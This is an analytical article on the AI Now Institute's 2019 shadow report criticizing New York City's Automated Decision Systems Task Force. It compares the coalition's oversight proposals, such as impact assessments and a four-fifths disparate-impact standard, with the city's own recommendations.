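# Confronting Black Boxes: the 2019 shadow report on New York City's oversight of algorithms

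## The law, the Task Force and the making of the shadow report

*Confronting Black Boxes* is a report on New York City's attempt to establish public oversight of the software its agencies use in making decisions. The AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, published it on 4 December 2019. Rashida Richardson, the institute's director of policy research, edited it. Its contributors were mostly civil rights lawyers, researchers and community organizers from a coalition that had followed the city's Automated Decision Systems Task Force (the Task Force) since before its first meeting. No other American jurisdiction had created such a task force by law. The Task Force worked from May 2018 to November 2019, and the mayor released its official report (the city's report) on 19 November, two weeks before the coalition published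 its own "shadow report".

### Automated decision systems in New York

An automated decision system, or ADS, is software or a computerized process that makes government decisions or helps officials make them. New York's Department of Education uses one to match students with high schools based on the students' choices. Because of a matching error in 2019, 144 students received false rejections from a sought-after school. In written comments that June, collected in its *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019), the AI Now Institute pointed out that students could appeal an assignment only on set grounds, such as medical hardship, and that these did not include a mistake by the system.

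More was at stake in the city's crime laboratory, where the chief medical examiner's staff wrote a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to interpret complex DNA samples. Thousands of criminal cases relied on it. According to ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*, the inventors had acknowledged a 30 percent margin of error for one key input, and the program could not account for relatives sharing DNA. No other laboratory in the country adopted it. The source code stayed secret until October 2017, when a federal judge granted ProPublica's motion to lift a protective order. By December the city had stopped using the tool on new cases, but the chief medical examiner saw no need to reopen old ones.

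Predictive policing software produces statistical estimates about crime from large data sets, and the police department uses them to direct its resources. Ángel Díaz of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Task Force how the center had tried to learn about the New York system. The police refused the center's records request and its appeal. The center sued and won a court order a little over a year later, then waited almost another year for some of the documents. Even with those documents, Díaz said, the center did not fully understand how the system worked. He worried about the data because ten years of New York crime records would reflect stop-and-frisk, a program that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents.

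The legal definition had to cover all of these very different systems. Local Law 49, whose text and history are in the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), defines an ADS as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that "are used to make or assist in making decisions". It expressly includes algorithms that come from machine learning, other artificial intelligence techniques or other data processing. An *agency* ADS is one that an agency uses for decisions about "rules, policies or actions implemented that impact the public", and the definition covers only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. Because an ADS can "assist in" making decisions, a program that only gives an official a number to look at can qualify.

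### From source code to a task force

James Vacca, who chaired the Council's Committee on Technology, introduced the bill on 24 August 2017. He was in his last term, and Richardson traces the bill to Vacca's inability to answer constituents who asked about the results such systems produced. He told ProPublica that its investigation of racially biased software for scoring defendants' risk had inspired him. His draft applied to any agency that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. The agency would have had to publish the source code and let members of the public submit their own data and see the results.

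The hearing on 16 October was the best attended in the committee's recent history, Vacca recalled in a Columbia Journalism Review report. Most of the public speakers supported the bill, including Richardson, who then worked for the New York Civil Liberties Union. City officials doubted that agencies could carry out the bill as written. They also feared that publishing code would expose city systems to attack, threaten residents' privacy and help people game the systems that deliver services. Technology companies also worried, because they owned much of the code.

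The bill shrank over the next two months. One autumn draft dropped the blanket duty to publish code and required the mayor to release a list of every ADS in city use, with its purpose and the decisions it affected. The city would also have had to publish, for each system, either a plan for releasing technical information or a detailed statement of what prevented its release. This draft added a task force to make recommendations. On 7 December, after negotiations, the committee took up a version that kept only the task force. The Council passed it 47 to 0 on 11 December.

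Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and in New York a bill becomes law if the mayor takes no action within 30 days. The New York City Council's record dates the law to 11 January 2018 and shows that the bill came back from the mayor unsigned on 17 January. The shadow report gives 17 January as the date of enactment, which is wrong, but its deadline of 11 May for convening the Task Force is correct, because the law allowed 120 days from when it took effect. De Blasio announced the chairs and outside members on 16 May, five days after the deadline.

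Local Law 49 gave the Task Force 18 months to make recommendations on six questions:

1. What criteria should determine which agency systems come under the procedures the Task Force recommends?
2. How can a person affected by a decision that involved an ADS request and receive an explanation of it?
3. How can the city find out whether a system disproportionately affects people by race, age, gender, disability, religion, immigration status or another protected characteristic?
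4. What should happen when a system with such an effect has harmed someone?
5. How should the city publish enough about each system for the public to "meaningfully assess" how it functions and how the city uses it, with technical information where appropriate?
6. Is it feasible to archive the systems and their data?

The law had broad exemptions. It did not require any disclosure that would break another law, interfere with a law enforcement investigation or operation, compromise public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. The same sentence also covers compliance with the recommendations, and its wording is ambiguous. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organization, read it as excusing agencies from following a recommendation only when one of these exemptions applied. The Task Force treated all its recommendations as advisory, which seems the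 safer reading because no other clause ordered agencies to adopt them.

Another clause let the chairs exclude members from meetings that touched on exempt information, so its drafters evidently expected that the Task Force might see some. But the law gave members no power to demand information from an agency, and much of the later dispute arose from this.

### Eighteen months of meetings

The Task Force had 17 members and three co-chairs, none of them paid for the work. By the time it reported, the chairs were Jeff Thamkittikasem, director of the Mayor's Office of Operations; Brittny Saunders, a deputy commissioner at the city's Commission on Human Rights; and Kelly Jin, the city's chief analytics officer. According to the biographies in the city's report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019), six of the 17 members were also officials. They came from the police, education,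 transportation, social services and children's services departments and from the mayor's criminal justice office. The other eleven came from universities, advocacy groups and the technology industry. Counting the chairs, outsiders outnumbered officials eleven to nine, though city staff ran the process.

Some of those outsiders were nominated partly because of the coalition. In January 2018 it had sent the mayor a letter suggesting appointees, and several of them got seats, including the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker. In August it sent the Task Force a second letter, which proposed a definition of ADS, made recommendations on the law's provisions, and listed more than 127 experts and organizations to consult.

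By then the members had taken up their first question, what counted as an ADS. The statute already defined the term, but so broadly that they could not agree whether a narrower definition would be better. According to Richardson, this took up most of the autumn and winter. The city's report is consistent with her account, stating that the members considered other definitions "over many months" and never reached consensus on one. Some members also worked on "ADS Cards", a form for a system's developers and operators to record specific details about it. The city had them abandon the cards at the start of 2019.

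Outside pressure grew that spring. The coalition complained on 1 March that the public had played no real part in the work. On 26 March the city comptroller wrote to the chairs to ask about eight types of system that agencies were using. The next day the Task Force announced two public forums, and the Council's technology committee called the chairs to a hearing on 4 April.

At that hearing, Thamkittikasem testified that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems, for the Task Force or for the public. Almost eleven months into the work, the chairs said under questioning that the members had still not agreed on a definition or reviewed a single New York City system. Two Task Force members, Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell University, agreed that no system had been reviewed and testified against the direction of the work. Stoyanovich and Barocas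 (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, wrote that members had asked for examples many times. The city had answered with concerns about privacy and security until the day before the hearing, when it suggested that it might provide two examples at an unspecified date. They asked that, if the city would not cooperate, the Council amend the law to give members legal authority to request information.

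A week later, AI Now published its own chart of systems the city was using, compiled from press reports and public documents.

The first forum, on fairness and accountability, took place at New York Law School on 30 April. The first two hours were for invited experts, and the rest was for the public. City & State (2019), a magazine on New York politics, reported that speakers offered definitions and named systems already in use, such as bus lane cameras, while the Task Force was reticent. It also reported that this contrast led some people to expect only broad recommendations. According to Richardson, the chairs ended the public part half an hour early, without explanation, after a series of pointed questions. Many of those questions came from coalition members, because nobody else had signed up to speak.

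The second forum, on transparency, followed on 30 May. The official transcript, *Public Engagement Forum* (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019), lists all three chairs and nine of the 17 members present. The chairs announced a checklist for deciding whether a tool counted as an ADS under Local Law 49. Other members then made clear in front of the audience that they had not all agreed to it.

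The Task Force then held meetings in the boroughs, which the two reports count differently. The shadow report records a meeting with a Brooklyn tenants' association, whose landlord planned to install face recognition at the entrance, and three community meetings in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx. The city's report lists six sessions because it includes two at an event of the city's youth department. It also gives the total number of public meetings as seven, although two forums and six sessions make eight. Attendance is harder to establish, but the shadow report describes a small turnout in Queens and says that the Task Force's website never carried details of the summer meetings.

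The members sorted privately through more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and one another, looking for ones they could all agree on. Once the city had worked out a procedure for legal review, they reviewed four real systems, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force does not date this review or describe the systems. On 19 November 2019 de Blasio released the city's report and signed an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer.

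### The shadow report

Richardson defines a shadow report as a formal review of a government report by a coalition of nongovernmental organizations. She says that her coalition's report, written in anticipation of the city's report, "does not formally review it". Its criticisms of the Task Force therefore concern the process, which its contributors had watched for two years, and when it recommends something that the city's report lacks, the contributors were not responding to the omission.

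The shadow report has four parts. The first is a timeline with a narrative of the bill, the Task Force and the coalition's campaign. The second and longest contains the policy recommendations. Some of these follow the provisions of Local Law 49, and others address agencies in general, particular New York agencies, or city and state officials with authority over them. The third part contains the contributors' advice, based on the New York experience, for other governments' task forces, advocacy coalitions, the general public and legislators. The last part collects public records of the process that were hard to find elsewhere.

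The report lists 26 contributors besides Richardson. Eight were her colleagues at AI Now, and most of the others came from civil liberties and legal groups such as the New York Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Brennan Center. Twenty-two organizations endorsed the report, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brooklyn tenants' association that the Task Force had met in June. Several dozen individuals also endorsed it, among them Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI.

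Two of the people named in the shadow report had taken part in the Task Force. Whittaker signed as an individual endorser, with her Task Force membership noted beside her name, and the city's report lists her among the members who contributed to it. Albert Fox Cahn, a contributor to the shadow report, had taken part throughout 2018 on behalf of the New York chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group. The coalition therefore had first-hand sources available for its account of the closed meetings. Because both were also parties to the dispute, that account is most reliable where the city's report or the April testimony supports it.

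## The coalition's case: full access and binding duties on agencies

The coalition's main complaint was that the Task Force had to answer six questions about the city's automated decision systems without knowing which systems the city had. Richardson writes that members needed local information to do what the law required and asked for it repeatedly. Many agencies resisted, or "only provided selective information about one system". That figure is too low for the whole 18 months, since members eventually reviewed four systems, but four examples could not have shown them which systems each agency used, or on whom.

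The complaint is stronger for some of the six questions than for others. Nobody can judge whether archiving the city's systems is feasible without knowing what data they hold and how often they change. Setting a deadline for explaining a decision requires much less knowledge of those systems. The coalition itself had drafted answers to all six questions by August 2018, also without a list of the city's systems.

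The coalition gave those answers in its 17 August letter to the Task Force, which the Brennan Center for Justice (2018) has put online. Many of the shadow report's proposals are revised versions of the letter's. The letter's appendix sorted more than 127 experts and organizations by subject, so that Task Force members could find public defenders who knew about bail or Legal Aid lawyers who knew about benefits. According to Richardson, the chairs thanked the coalition but never followed up, and the Task Force engaged few of the people listed. Three of them were among the eight invited experts who spoke at the public forums: Sarah Kaufman, on transportation, and Chancey Fleet and Aaron Pallas, whom the letter lists under disability rights and education respectively.

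In *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, a short history published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a coalition member, Greyerbiehl (2020) points out that the outside groups agreed on a definition of ADS within weeks and the Task Force never did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the letter's signatories were mostly advocates and researchers who wanted similar things, and no city agency had to sign.

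### What a review body needs

The coalition drew four main lessons for other governments. The first was that a review body must have legal authority to obtain information about every existing system, with no special exemptions. The body could then analyze a representative set instead of every system. Local Law 49 gave the Task Force no such authority, and the coalition thought the law's exemptions for law enforcement and public safety left too much to the agencies' judgment.

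The body also needs a budget. Members of New York's Task Force worked unpaid, which is easier for a professor or a company researcher than for a tenant organizer. The coalition wanted money for members whose jobs did not cover the work, for childcare during evening meetings and for independent experts. Greyerbiehl writes that the Task Force at first had a private foundation instead, the Jain Family Foundation, which drafted language and policy documents for members to ratify. The arrangement ended after members raised concerns.

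People affected by the systems should be members, because consultation alone would leave them outside the deliberations. A parent who has been through a child welfare investigation may be able to contradict an official's account of how the agency uses a risk score. Finally, the body should pay for public education. In its letter of 1 March 2019, published by the AI Now Institute (2019), the coalition called public engagement and communication "necessary predicates" to anything the Task Force published. Without the city's involvement, a group of Harvard graduate students built a website, automating.nyc, to explain the subject to New Yorkers.

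### A fraud score under the proposed rules

To illustrate the coalition's proposals for agencies, suppose a company offers New York's welfare agency software that gives every application for cash assistance a fraud score from 0 to 100. Staff would approve low-scoring applications at once and send the rest to investigators. The software could make mistakes. The AI Now Institute told the Task Force about a flawed algorithm that had wrongly disqualified several small New York businesses from food-subsidy payments for alleged fraud.

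The agency would first decide whether the software was an ADS. The coalition's definition covers software, systems and processes meant to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making". The fraud score qualifies. So do the procedures staff follow when they use it, because the definition includes the processes for implementing a tool.

On its face, the definition also covers a spell-checker, which *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) had used as its example of something no agency should have to assess. The coalition mentions decisions "that impact human welfare", but only in a sentence about what systems "can include", so the phrase does not narrow the definition. To address the problem, the coalition proposes that each agency keep a public record of the systems it covers and the ones it leaves out, with reasons. Anyone could challenge an exclusion. An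 agency could exclude whole categories, such as short-lived Excel formulas that do not inform significant policy decisions. That would save a lot of paperwork, but the coalition offers no general test for what an agency may exclude, so disputes about scope would be over the record instead of the definition.

Before buying the software, the agency would carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a published study of the system's likely effects. The proposal comes from a framework that Reisman and colleagues wrote at AI Now, modeled partly on federal environmental impact statements. Under this framework, an agency publishes its definition of ADS, discloses the system's purpose and reach, assesses it for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and plans how outside researchers will get access. The public then comments. Anyone who thinks the assessment is inadequate can challenge it before an oversight body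 or a court, and the agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

The coalition kept the self-assessment and the comment period, and required the agency to respond to comments before posting a final version. The 2018 letter had asked for an assessment "preferably" before an agency acquired a system. The shadow report dropped "preferably," which made the timing stricter. During the comment period for the fraud score, a welfare recipient could point out that people with irregular work report changing incomes, which the software might wrongly flag as dishonesty.

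If the agency went ahead, the contract would have to require the vendor to provide enough information for the agency to be accountable for the software. This would include details of the training and test data, a plain-language explanation of how the software reaches a score, any records of tests for bias, the vendor's marketing claims and its plans for updates. The vendor or the agency would publish a validation study, repeated regularly, covering accuracy, disparate impact and whether the software was better than existing practice. The vendor would also waive trade-secret claims that prevented independent review, and the agency would not buy from a vendor that refused.

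The coalition also told agencies not to indemnify vendors, which means promising to cover a vendor's legal costs if the system harms someone. It reasoned that a vendor with such a promise has less reason to worry about its own design errors. The only company it names as demanding indemnification is SAS Institute, and it cites the license for a graphics extension to the Chrome browser. That license is weak evidence about contracts for fraud software, though the coalition's reasoning does not depend on it.

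The fraud score would then go on a public list, arranged by agency and available online and in print at public libraries. The entry would explain the score's purpose, the decisions it affects, the kinds of people likely to be affected, how to challenge a result and how the agency chose the cut-off between low and high scores. It would also include source code, every version of the software, training materials for staff, test records, privacy documents and information about audits.

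An applicant for benefits could ask the agency to explain a decision. The agency would have five business days to respond, rather than the normal 20 days, because the coalition counts benefits eligibility as a critical matter. It would have to tell the applicant how to appeal and by when. It would also publish how many decisions involved the software, how many people asked for explanations, and how many challenged the result and won.

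It is less clear what else the applicant would learn. In the Brennan Center for Justice copy of the 2018 letter, the coalition asked for an explanation of the specific decision. The shadow report lists more items, but all are general: the system's function and purpose, how staff use it, and how the agency measures its value. An agency could provide all of this without telling the applicant why the score was high. The coalition may not have intended the change, since it still wanted vendors' documents to help agencies explain how a system reached a result, but the 2018 wording was better for the applicant.

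The agency would also keep a plain-text log of changes to the software and the reasons for them, along with related messages between its staff and the vendor. It would publish how long it kept these records. Some developers retrain their models several times a day, so the software that scored an application in March may differ from the version in use when the applicant appeals in June.

### Measuring disparate impact and responding to it

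Even a good explanation of one decision reveals little about how a system treats whole groups. Reisman and colleagues give the example of stop-and-frisk, in which more than 80 percent of the people New York police stopped were Black or Latino men, a pattern that an explanation of a single stop would not have shown. The coalition therefore wanted every agency to adopt a standard for disparate impact, and offered a version of the "four-fifths rule" that agencies could adapt.

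The rule comes from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (EEOC, 1978). Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths, or 80 percent, of the highest group's rate. For example, if staff using the fraud score immediately approved 30 percent of applicants in group A but only 21 percent in group B, the ratio would be 0.7, which is below 0.8. Under the coalition's proposal, the agency would then have to stop using the score unless it publicly explained why the score was necessary for an important agency interest and why no less discriminatory alternative would serve. A different cut-off might be such an alternative. If it raised group B's rate to 24 percent and left group A's at 30, the ratio would be exactly 0.8.

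The coalition's wording does not match this calculation. Its standard applies when rates differ "by four-fifths or more". Read literally, this means the agency would not have to explain anything unless group B's approval rate was at least four-fifths lower than group A's, which is 6 percent or less if group A's is 30. The coalition almost certainly did not mean this, but the 2018 letter used the same wording and nobody corrected it.

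There is a harder problem with harmful outcomes. The EEOC wrote its rule for outcomes that people want, such as getting a job. The coalition's version covers any system that "selects or affects" people, and a fraud score can select someone for an investigation. Suppose the agency later runs the score on existing recipients as well, and stops payments to 5 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. The result of the test now depends on which outcome the agency counts:

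| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Application approved at once | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| Application sent to investigators | 70% | 79% | 0.89 |
| Payments stopped | 5% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Payments continued | 95% | 90% | 0.95 |

People in group B are twice as likely to lose their payments, yet the agency would easily pass the test if it counted the people who kept them. For a harmful outcome, it makes more sense to compare the rates of harm directly. The group with the higher rate is then the one at a disadvantage, so the hiring rule has to be reversed. The coalition let each agency tailor the standard to its own system, so an agency could choose whichever version it passed.

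The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If staff approve three of ten applicants in one group and two of ten in another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more approval in the second group would remove the difference. The EEOC guidelines allow for this, and they also recognize that a gap smaller than one-fifth can matter if it is statistically and practically significant. The coalition's example includes neither qualification. The guidelines may also be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review. A city could still use the four-fifths threshold in its own rules.

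If the fraud score caused harm or a disparate impact, the agency would have to stop using it immediately, as long as there was a comparable process without automation. There is one in this case, because investigators could go back to reviewing applications themselves. If stopping would do more harm, the agency would announce a redesign and bring in people from the affected groups within the first 90 days. This duty to stop does not fit well with the four-fifths standard, which lets an agency keep a system with a disparate impact if the agency can publicly justify it. The coalition does not explain which rule takes priority.

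In 2018 the coalition wanted people to be able to sue, as a last resort, over discriminatory results. By 2019 it wanted that right for anyone injured by an agency's use of an ADS, provided the use was the "proximate cause" of the injury, meaning that the law regards the link as close enough for liability. An applicant who lost benefits because of a plain data error could then sue without proving discrimination. The coalition does not discuss how many claims this large extension might bring.

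### Children's services, schools and police

The coalition also made proposals for particular agencies. It said the Administration for Children's Services, which investigates reports of abuse and neglect, should never remove a child solely because of a system's prediction, and that removals should require court authorization. Richardson reports that the agency removed 1,854 children without court authorization in fiscal year 2018, and that courts did not later approve at least 20 percent of these cases. A system trained on those records might treat mistaken removals as correct ones. In Illinois, the child welfare department found that its predictive system had wrongly assessed most children and missed some who later died of abuse or neglect.

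The coalition wanted the Department of Education to release the choices students enter into the school matching system and the resulting matches, together with demographic data. The city already published enrollment by school, but it is impossible to tell from those figures whether a group is missing from a school because its members did not apply or because they applied and did not get in, and the two problems have different remedies. If the department could not release the data without exposing individual students, an independent evaluator would examine it and publish the results, and the department would then hold a public hearing.

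The police department would keep a public, continuously updated list of its systems, with a simple description of each. It would also publish a racial-equity impact assessment for every system it used or planned to use. The coalition wants these assessments because arrest records reflect police activity as well as crime. If officers arrest Black and Latino people more often for the same conduct, software trained on those records will send officers back to the same neighborhoods. Remedies in the assessment could include a ban on data from discriminatory enforcement practices.

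### Enforcement and purchasing

Agencies would have little reason to follow these requirements if nobody could enforce them, so the coalition asked the Council to create a permanent independent body. The body would help implement new rules, take action against agencies that broke them, and assess when advances in technology required changes. The idea was already in the 2018 letter. Neither document specifies who would appoint the body's members or what penalties it could impose. The closest thing to a penalty is a separate suggestion that the city make some agency funding conditional on meeting disclosure standards, with outside auditors checking compliance.

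The coalition proposed changes to the purchasing rules that would catch some problems earlier. Agencies would have to buy ADS through open, competitive bidding. An agency that wanted to consider only one supplier would have to publish its reasons, and the Council or the comptroller could refuse the request. City rules already required a review of the market and the likely cost before most purchases above $100,000. Several systems cost less than that, so the coalition wanted the review for cheaper sole-source purchases as well. A fully automated system would have to begin as a limited trial. This requirement would not apply to the fraud score, because staff act on its results, but the coalition encouraged the city to consider trials for every ADS.

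The coalition also wanted higher standards for vendors in sensitive fields such as benefits and criminal justice. As evidence, it cited an "accuracy rate" in the 60 percent range for the best-known tools that predict reoffending before trial. The figure is actually an AUC score, not the share of predictions that are correct. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. Coin-flipping would score 50 percent, so the tools are still poor.

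Purchasing rules do not cover software that a city gets for free. Reisman and colleagues report that the data company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police, which made the platform less visible to the city council, and that New York's police had bought surveillance technology with money from a private foundation. Their impact assessment would apply no matter how an agency obtained a system.

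### The cost of oversight and the limits of disclosure

The coalition did not estimate the cost of its proposals. It asked for an annual budget to make documents accessible, run public meetings, and train staff and librarians to help residents. Vendors could do some of the work under their contracts, though they would presumably charge for it. Reisman and colleagues had worried that outside audits could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and affected communities, and suggested paying auditors or funding an independent oversight office.

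The coalition's main reply on cost is that the city did not know what the systems themselves cost. Agencies often buy them to save money but seldom check afterward whether they did. The coalition wanted the comptroller to add up the full expense, including maintenance, data storage and lawsuits over failures. It also wanted agencies to explain why they chose software over spending the money directly on people. One study that Richardson cites linked modest increases in mothers' income from child support to a drop of roughly 10 percent in child maltreatment. These are good reasons to count the costs, but they do not establish that oversight would pay for itself, and the broad definition of ADS makes its cost hard to predict.

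If the welfare agency published the fraud score's code and cut-off, a dishonest applicant could work out which answers produced a low score. City officials had made this objection to Vacca's original bill. The coalition insists that there should be "no exceptions" to publishing the list, but its next sentence makes an exception for agencies with legal or practical objections. Such an agency would send the Council and the comptroller a detailed statement of what it wanted to withhold and what it could safely release, and they would hold annual hearings. The coalition does not say who would decide if they disagreed with the agency.

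Privacy is the more serious problem for the fraud score, because welfare applications contain details of people's income, health and families. In 2018 the coalition proposed giving outside researchers and experts the information they needed to test for disparities. The shadow report extended this access to the public and suggested that the information might include the "full set" of a system's past decisions. It called for anonymization wherever possible, but in a small group even anonymous records may identify someone. For schools, the coalition proposed an independent evaluator with access to the data and a duty to publish the results. That arrangement would suit welfare records better than public access. It might also reduce the need to publish code, since Reisman and colleagues thought that researchers could analyze many systems from their inputs, their outputs and simple information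 about the algorithm.

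## The city's case: central guidance introduced in phases, and how the two reports were received

City officials also worried about the burden of oversight, beginning with the law's broad definition of an ADS. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force pointed out that Local Law 49, read literally, covers a spreadsheet in which a clerk adds up figures with a formula and uses the total to make a decision. It arguably covers a web search as well. If agencies had the same duties for such tools as for advanced machine-learning models, they could spend most of their time documenting software that nobody had complained about.

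Some members still preferred the broad wording because a narrower one might leave out tools that deserved scrutiny. Others thought the broad wording would draw attention away from the systems the Council had in mind and lead to recommendations that no agency could carry out. Even the word "decision" was difficult to define, since a single agency action can follow a long series of smaller choices and approvals. The members could not agree on a new definition, so they turned to the law's question about criteria. They proposed that agencies rank their tools by priority and deal with the most important first.

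### Priorities, legal review and consensus

The ranking would depend on whether a tool uses personal information or machine learning, how easy it is to explain, what it saves, which existing checks apply to its results, and how large and lasting its effects could be. The hypothetical fraud score for welfare applicants would probably rank high, because it uses personal data and can delay someone's income.

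But the Task Force did not say how to weight these considerations. A spreadsheet that calculates benefits is simple and easy to explain, which suggests a low priority, but an error in it could cost a family its rent money. The Task Force also left unclear whether a large saving should raise or lower a tool's priority. Another consideration is whether a tool is "only exploratory or pre-decisional". An agency could describe the fraud score that way because investigators make the final decision, although the statute plainly covers software that assists in making decisions. The members discussed more exact ranking questions and concluded that a full framework needed more time and might have to differ between agencies.

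Officials also had legal reasons for caution. Most Task Force members worked outside government, so showing them a system raised the same concerns about privacy, security and vendors' code that had come up in 2017. The city wanted lawyers to review each example first. These concerns are a strong argument for care with data and code, but a much weaker one for withholding a list of systems and their purposes from members.

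The Task Force also chose to recommend only what its members could agree on. Local Law 49 did not require this, and the members could have published majority and minority proposals instead. They argued that recommendations agency officials had already accepted were most likely to take effect. They also admitted that they had sometimes chosen a general recommendation over a more specific one to reach agreement.

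Some members had wanted a more exact ranking framework and a detailed list of what agencies should report about each system, including why they used it, its technical features and any evaluations. Others replied that so much detail would suggest more certainty than the Task Force had about the consequences. The coalition's four-fifths standard somewhat supports this objection, since its published wording does not match the rule it came from.

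### The eight recommendations

The Task Force made eight main recommendations, grouped under three themes and divided into 27 smaller ones. The first theme was the city's capacity to manage ADS. The Task Force recommended that the city create a central source of guidance, introduce management practices in phases, and give agencies the staff, money and training they need. The second theme was public discussion. The Task Force recommended that the city teach residents about ADS and involve them, including the communities that a particular system affects, in later work.

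The last theme was day-to-day management. The Task Force recommended a framework for reporting and publishing information, better answers to people who question or challenge a decision that involved an ADS, and an internal process for assessing disproportionate impact. It preferred to build on existing procedures where possible. For example, someone who receives a summons can already ask for a hearing at the city's administrative tribunal and then go to court. The Task Force wanted such channels to include relevant information about any ADS.

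The Task Force proposed that a central office, which it called an "Organizational Structure", do most of the new work. The office would train agency staff, run a website where residents could ask about particular decisions, and write guidelines on ranking, purchasing, data retention and assessment. It would also review what agencies reported and recommend ways to resolve problems. The Task Force did not propose that the office approve systems before agencies bought them, and gave it no power to order an agency to stop using one.

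Some members wanted the office to have enforcement and compliance powers. Others disagreed, and the members also argued about what the office could legally do. The Task Force did not explain which laws would limit the office's powers. It recommended only the functions its members could agree on.

Local Law 49 asked for recommendations on the "development and implementation" of several procedures, which can arguably be read to include the Task Force's proposal for an office to develop them. The Task Force fell short more clearly on the feasibility of archiving. It recommended keeping old versions of published reports, but for the systems themselves it mostly raised further questions, such as which parts to keep, for how long and at what cost, and it listed archiving among its unresolved topics.

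### Differences from the coalition's proposals

| Issue | The city's report | The coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Keep the legal definition, and let agencies start with their highest-priority tools | Adopt a broad definition, and make agencies publish and defend any exclusions |
| Disclosure | Publish information after legal and security review, starting with the highest-priority tools | Publish a list of all covered systems, with technical information such as source code |
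| Disparate impact | Agencies assess high-priority systems using central guidelines | Every agency adopts a standard and assesses systems before acquiring them |
| Enforcement | A central office gives advice | An independent body takes action against agencies, and injured people can sue |

Both groups accepted that agencies should not treat a trivial spreadsheet like a system that affects someone's benefits, but they disagreed about the default. The coalition wanted agencies to announce publicly when they excluded a tool, so that people could object. Under the city's plan, agencies would work down their rankings "as resources permit", and a tool near the bottom might stay out of public view for years. The Task Force recommended quality checks on the rankings and public comment on the guidelines, but neither would help much if residents did not know that a tool existed. A short inventory would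 have taken far less work than full documentation, and the autumn 2017 draft of the bill had included such a list.

On disclosure, the city's report is closer to the coalition's position than the table suggests. The Task Force thought agencies might report a system's purpose, the types of data it uses, the choice of model, a description of the source code and the results of assessments. It differed from the coalition mainly in not asking for the code itself and in repeatedly limiting publication to what was legally permissible. Most members agreed that vendors' proprietary restrictions could keep important information from the public, but left that problem for later. In its comments to the Task Force, the AI Now Institute had argued that vendors often had no evidence that legitimate inspection or auditing would hurt them competitively. That argument answers part of the trade-secret objection,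 but not the objections about privacy and security.

The city's plan for assessing disparate impact was better than the coalition's in one respect, because agencies were to compare errors as well as outcomes. Suppose the fraud score flags 100 of 1,000 applicants for investigation in each of two groups, A and B. The rates are equal, so the score passes the four-fifths test. But if 80 of the 100 people flagged in group A had committed fraud and only 40 of those in group B had, the software wrongly flagged 20 honest people in group A and 60 in group B. The coalition's four-fifths example would miss this difference, though its proposed validation studies might reveal it.

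If an assessment found a harmful disparity, however, the city's plan required only that officials meet and draw up an action plan for reducing the effects "as appropriate". The agency could keep using the fraud score in the meantime, whereas the coalition wanted it to stop at once if investigators could do the work without the software. The city's plan therefore depended on agencies' willingness to cooperate, and the Task Force had struggled to get information from them.

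### Access and participation

The shadow report counts only one system that agencies showed the Task Force, while the city's report counts four. Richardson cites two sources for the lower figure: an April 2019 press article and Cahn's September 2019 opinion piece in the NY Daily News, *The irony behind de Blasio's proposed robot tax*. Cahn complained that the city was withholding information but did not identify the one system. Both articles came out before the city's report, so they cannot show that its figure is wrong.

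The figure of one may have been right earlier. But the coalition published its report after the city's and cited the city's report elsewhere, so it could have corrected or explained the number.

Even four systems may not have given members enough to work with. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) pointed out that the city's report does not explain how members reviewed the systems or what they learned. The Task Force did record that its members had disagreed about whether to look at real examples. Some strongly believed they had to, while others raised the legal concerns and doubted that anyone could tell which tools met such a broad definition. The doubt about the definition is weak, because members could have started with a system that obviously met it, such as the one that matches students with high schools.

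Cahn made a more serious accusation in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*. He wrote, without giving a source, that the city already had "model cards" describing the performance, intended use and data of dozens of systems, and kept them from the Task Force. He also described outright refusals in the spring of 2019, when he had stopped attending but was still in touch with other members.

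City Hall's reply appeared in *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, a CityLab article republished by Nextgov. A spokesman said that Cahn had misrepresented the facts and had represented his employer at only three of several dozen meetings, working sessions, forums and roundtables. That comparison is unfair to Cahn, because the total includes public events held months after he left. The quoted reply did not address the model cards, and the city did not answer when CityLab asked why it had provided no catalog of systems.

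The city's evidence of public participation is also incomplete, because the Task Force did not say how many of its 400-odd recommendations came from the public. Laura Feyer, a mayoral spokeswoman, told PoliticsNY (*"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report*) that the Task Force had documented all comments and used them in its deliberations. The Task Force's report does not list the recommendations or explain why members rejected particular ones.

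The Task Force held sessions in all five boroughs, streamed its two forums live and posted transcripts. The coalition complained mainly about the smaller meetings. According to Richardson, the only public notices for the Queens meeting were at the library that hosted it and on the Twitter account of Council Member Peter Koo, who had asked the Task Force to list the meeting on its website. The mismatch in the city's count of public meetings is probably innocent, since counting the two sessions at the youth department's event as one gives seven.

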